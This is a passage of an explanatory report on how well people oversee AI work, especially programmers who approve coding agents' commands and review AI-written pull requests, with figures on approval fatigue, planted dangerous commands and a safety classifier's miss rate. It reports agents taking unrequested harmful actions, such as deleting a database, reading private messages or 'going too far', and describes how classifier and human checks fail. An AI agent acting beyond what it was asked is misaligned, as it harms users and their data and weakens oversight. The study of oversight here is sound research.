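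The results on bonuses conflict less than they appear to, because the bonuses rewarded different things. An accuracy bonus rewards right answers whatever their source, so if the AI is right more often than the worker, accepting its answer may be the best way to earn the bonus. Holstein and colleagues paid workers for working independently, and the workers' behaviour changed dramatically. People can choose to work independently, or at least appear to, but they have less control over whether they are right. An extra three pence won't necessarily help someone make out a distorted photograph. Holstein and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues, who found that performance pay improves quality only in tasks where extra effort helps.

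### How piece rates make checking more expensive

Only the pathology experiment compared people with and without a deadline. The experiments by Holstein and Beck and their colleagues studied pay, and Holstein's participants all had the same five minutes. The other two studied neither time pressure nor pay. Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the AI, and Jain and colleagues varied the help reviewers got from it. None of these experiments shows how a bonus for careful checking would work for people who also lose money by being slow.

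The bonus condition gives some idea of what to expect, because reviewers who are paid for speed lose money when they stop to check. Suppose a reviewer earns 50 cents per item and can approve one unread in 10 seconds or check it properly in 60. The reviewer could approve five more items in the extra 50 seconds, so each check costs $2.50 in lost pay. If 1% of items contain an error, finding one takes about 100 checks, and a bonus would have to be at least $250 per error found to make up for the lost pay. A reviewer on an hourly wage with no quota loses no pay by checking, so if the effort of each check is worth 10 cents, a bonus of $10 per error found is enough.

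A quota has a similar effect on a reviewer who has fallen behind, and a speed target would similarly affect a programmer who reviews AI-written code. Removing the piece rate or quota might therefore do more to encourage careful checking than adding a bonus for accuracy.

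## Programmers who approve the work of AI agents

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks by editing files and running commands. If a programmer asks one to fix a login error, it might read the relevant files, change some code, run the tests and try again if they fail. While it works, it may stop to ask permission for a single action, such as running a command, and the programmer approves or rejects it. When it finishes, the programmer or a colleague can review the whole change, usually as a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into the shared codebase.

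A programmer reading a pull request can spot a bug in the new code but may not see that the agent ran a command that deleted a database along the way. Programmers who review code carefully also don't always review the agent's actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Some of these approvals may be reasonable, since a request to read an ordinary project file needs little thought.

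A permission prompt resembles an alarm, but a prompt that appears before every command doesn't help programmers tell which commands are dangerous, and probably very few are.

### How often programmers approve

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before it ran commands or modified files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. The two counts may cover different users, so the higher one does not show that people became less careful.

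Many users stop answering prompts as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. According to Anthropic, new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

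The Greek Courier's copy of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes the caveat that manual approval was the default setting. Some users may have wanted fewer prompts all along and only later changed the setting. People who reach 750 sessions also probably liked working this way from the start, so the comparison does not show how much any one person changed.

Turning off the prompts makes the programmer's job more like that of a driver using Level 2 automation, who has to notice problems unaided. The higher interruption rate suggests that experienced users still watch, but it doesn't measure how many problems they missed.

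Programmers' own accounts suggest that they check some of an agent's permission requests more carefully than others. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about these requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

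### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

An approval rate of 93% or 97% could mean that people approve out of habit, or that nearly all the requests were harmless and people were right to approve them. Anthropic leans towards the first explanation, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Deciding between the two requires knowing how often people approve harmful requests.

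Suppose that two reviewers each receive the same 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected, out of 20 | 18 | 1 |
| Harmless requests rejected, out of 980 | 52 | 69 |
| All requests approved | 93% | 93% |
| Harmful requests caught | 90% | 5% |

The careful reviewer turns down some harmless requests because they don't fit the task. The careless one clicks "no" now and then, more or less at random. If $b$ is the share of requests that are harmful, and a reviewer rejects a share $h$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, the approval rate is

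$$1-bh-(1-b)f.$$

Catching every harmful request instead of none lowers the approval rate by only $b$, which is two percentage points here. A perfect reviewer would reject only the 20 harmful requests and approve the other 98%.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, and takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely than single commands. That may be true, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users may reject one just to ask for changes.

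People may also approve commands because they can't judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, points out that approval prompts show a command but not its effect. A request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains, so a more attentive programmer would not necessarily catch more harmful commands.

### Dangerous commands planted among the prompts

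Anthropic's August article reports how often people caught harmful requests in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in its "auto mode", an AI model that decides whether to block an action. The classifier blocked 89% of them.

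The classifier let through 116 of the commands, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%. They caught nearly 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. So a person with this level of attention would be a poor backup for the classifier, because the commands it misses seem to be ones that people miss too.

This is much better evidence of habit than the overall approval rate, but it probably exaggerates the problem. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad command, so they had little reason to stop and read it. Anthropic also ran the study and had a product to promote.

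Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like alarm fatigue, and a cry-wolf effect may have contributed, since every earlier prompt had been for something harmless. But testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, so the lower figure may partly reflect a less careful group.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the percentage for auto mode would be lower even if it prevented no harmful actions.

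### A company that set out to double its output

Programmers who review finished changes face a different problem: the amount they have to read. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

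| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Little changed when the company announced its target, but it roughly met the target after ten months. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI tools and kept growing with use. Developers chose when to start, so the size of AI's effect is uncertain.

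The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many as before without comment.

On these figures, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, even though their share of the total nearly halved. Reviewers therefore did not do less work, but the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

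The target may have worked like a piece rate, since it counted merged pull requests and gave programmers no credit for time spent on colleagues' code. But the workload doubled over the same period, so the study can't show whether the target itself made anyone hurry.

When people reviewed AI-written code, they were not obviously careless. Pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. They were about as likely as the others to get a human review.

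*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, humans reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. For people who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had such agents, so part of the difference comes from who uses agents rather than from the agents themselves.

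### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, often because the earlier change caused a fault. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly. If reviewers had become careless, one might expect more faulty code to get through and more reverts to follow.

But someone has to notice a fault before anyone can revert it. Suppose that a share $d$ of changes contain a serious fault, reviewers catch a share $h$ of these, and people later notice and revert a share $s$ of the rest. The share of changes that people revert is then

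$$d(1-h)s.$$

The revert rate can stay the same while more faulty changes get past review. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty. If reviewers catch half of these, faulty changes that get through make up 2% of all changes, and if people later revert half of those, the revert rate is 1%. If reviewers instead catch a quarter, that share rises to 3%, but the revert rate is still 1% if people later revert a third of what gets through.

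There are two good reasons why $s$ might fall along with $h$. When fewer people have read the code, fewer can trace a fault to the change that caused it. With an agent, writing a repair may also be quicker than undoing the original change. He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests and 1.4 times for reverts. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired new AI-written code or old faults. After they accounted for how busy developers were, an AI-written change was no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature, which is some evidence against the extra fixes being repairs to new AI-written code.

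The revert rate could also have stayed flat because the automated reviewers caught problems that people no longer caught, or because the AI wrote better code. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, which seems right. The merge rate is an even worse measure of how carefully people review, because it stays high when a reviewer approves everything unread.

### Fewer prompts, risky actions only, or a review at the end

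If people approve out of habit because they see too many prompts, showing fewer should help. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

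| | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| Person approves only actions a model flagged | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, so people who saw fewer prompts had the same chances to block them, but they did not block more. People who set their own rules did worst. They could choose "never" for a whole category, such as spending money, but they usually chose "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted.

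Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, however. Unrequested actions were also common, at 39% of all actions, whereas a programmer may see hundreds of harmless commands for each harmful one. Prompting only for risky actions should make more difference when harmful ones are that rare. Anthropic's engineering article reports that its classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of real use and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful and a programmer gets a prompt only when such a classifier flags an action. The programmer would get about 48 prompts instead of 10,000, and about 8 of the 48 (17%) would concern a harmful action, up from 0.1%.

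About two harmful actions would never reach the programmer, so this arrangement is better only if people pay more attention to the remaining prompts. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of harmful actions when they saw everything. To improve on that, programmers would have to catch more than about 16% of the harmful actions the classifier flags. That seems achievable, since people find more targets when targets are more common. A programmer who already catches 90% would do worse with the classifier, because 17% of the harmful actions would go ahead without a prompt. That miss rate is based on only 52 examples, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30%. Anthropic advises against using the classifier in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems.

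In auto mode, a classifier normally blocks risky actions instead of prompting the user to approve them. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode returns to manual approval. Its results therefore measure the classifier much more than they measure human attention.

Reviewing a change after the fact lets programmers see all of it at once, instead of guessing at the effect of each command. This suits edits to code, which programmers can undo from saved versions. Actions that could leak passwords or delete data that nobody backed up need a check beforehand, because later review can't undo the damage. Many programmers seem to agree. When Wu and colleagues asked programmers what would make them give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers involved limiting the scope of agents' actions or making those actions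 visible or reversible.

None of these studies compared all three arrangements on the same work. Removing prompts may also give reviewers more work. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though these customers chose to use it and may have been more productive anyway. At a company like the one He and colleagues studied, any extra pull requests would go to reviewers who already had twice as many as before.
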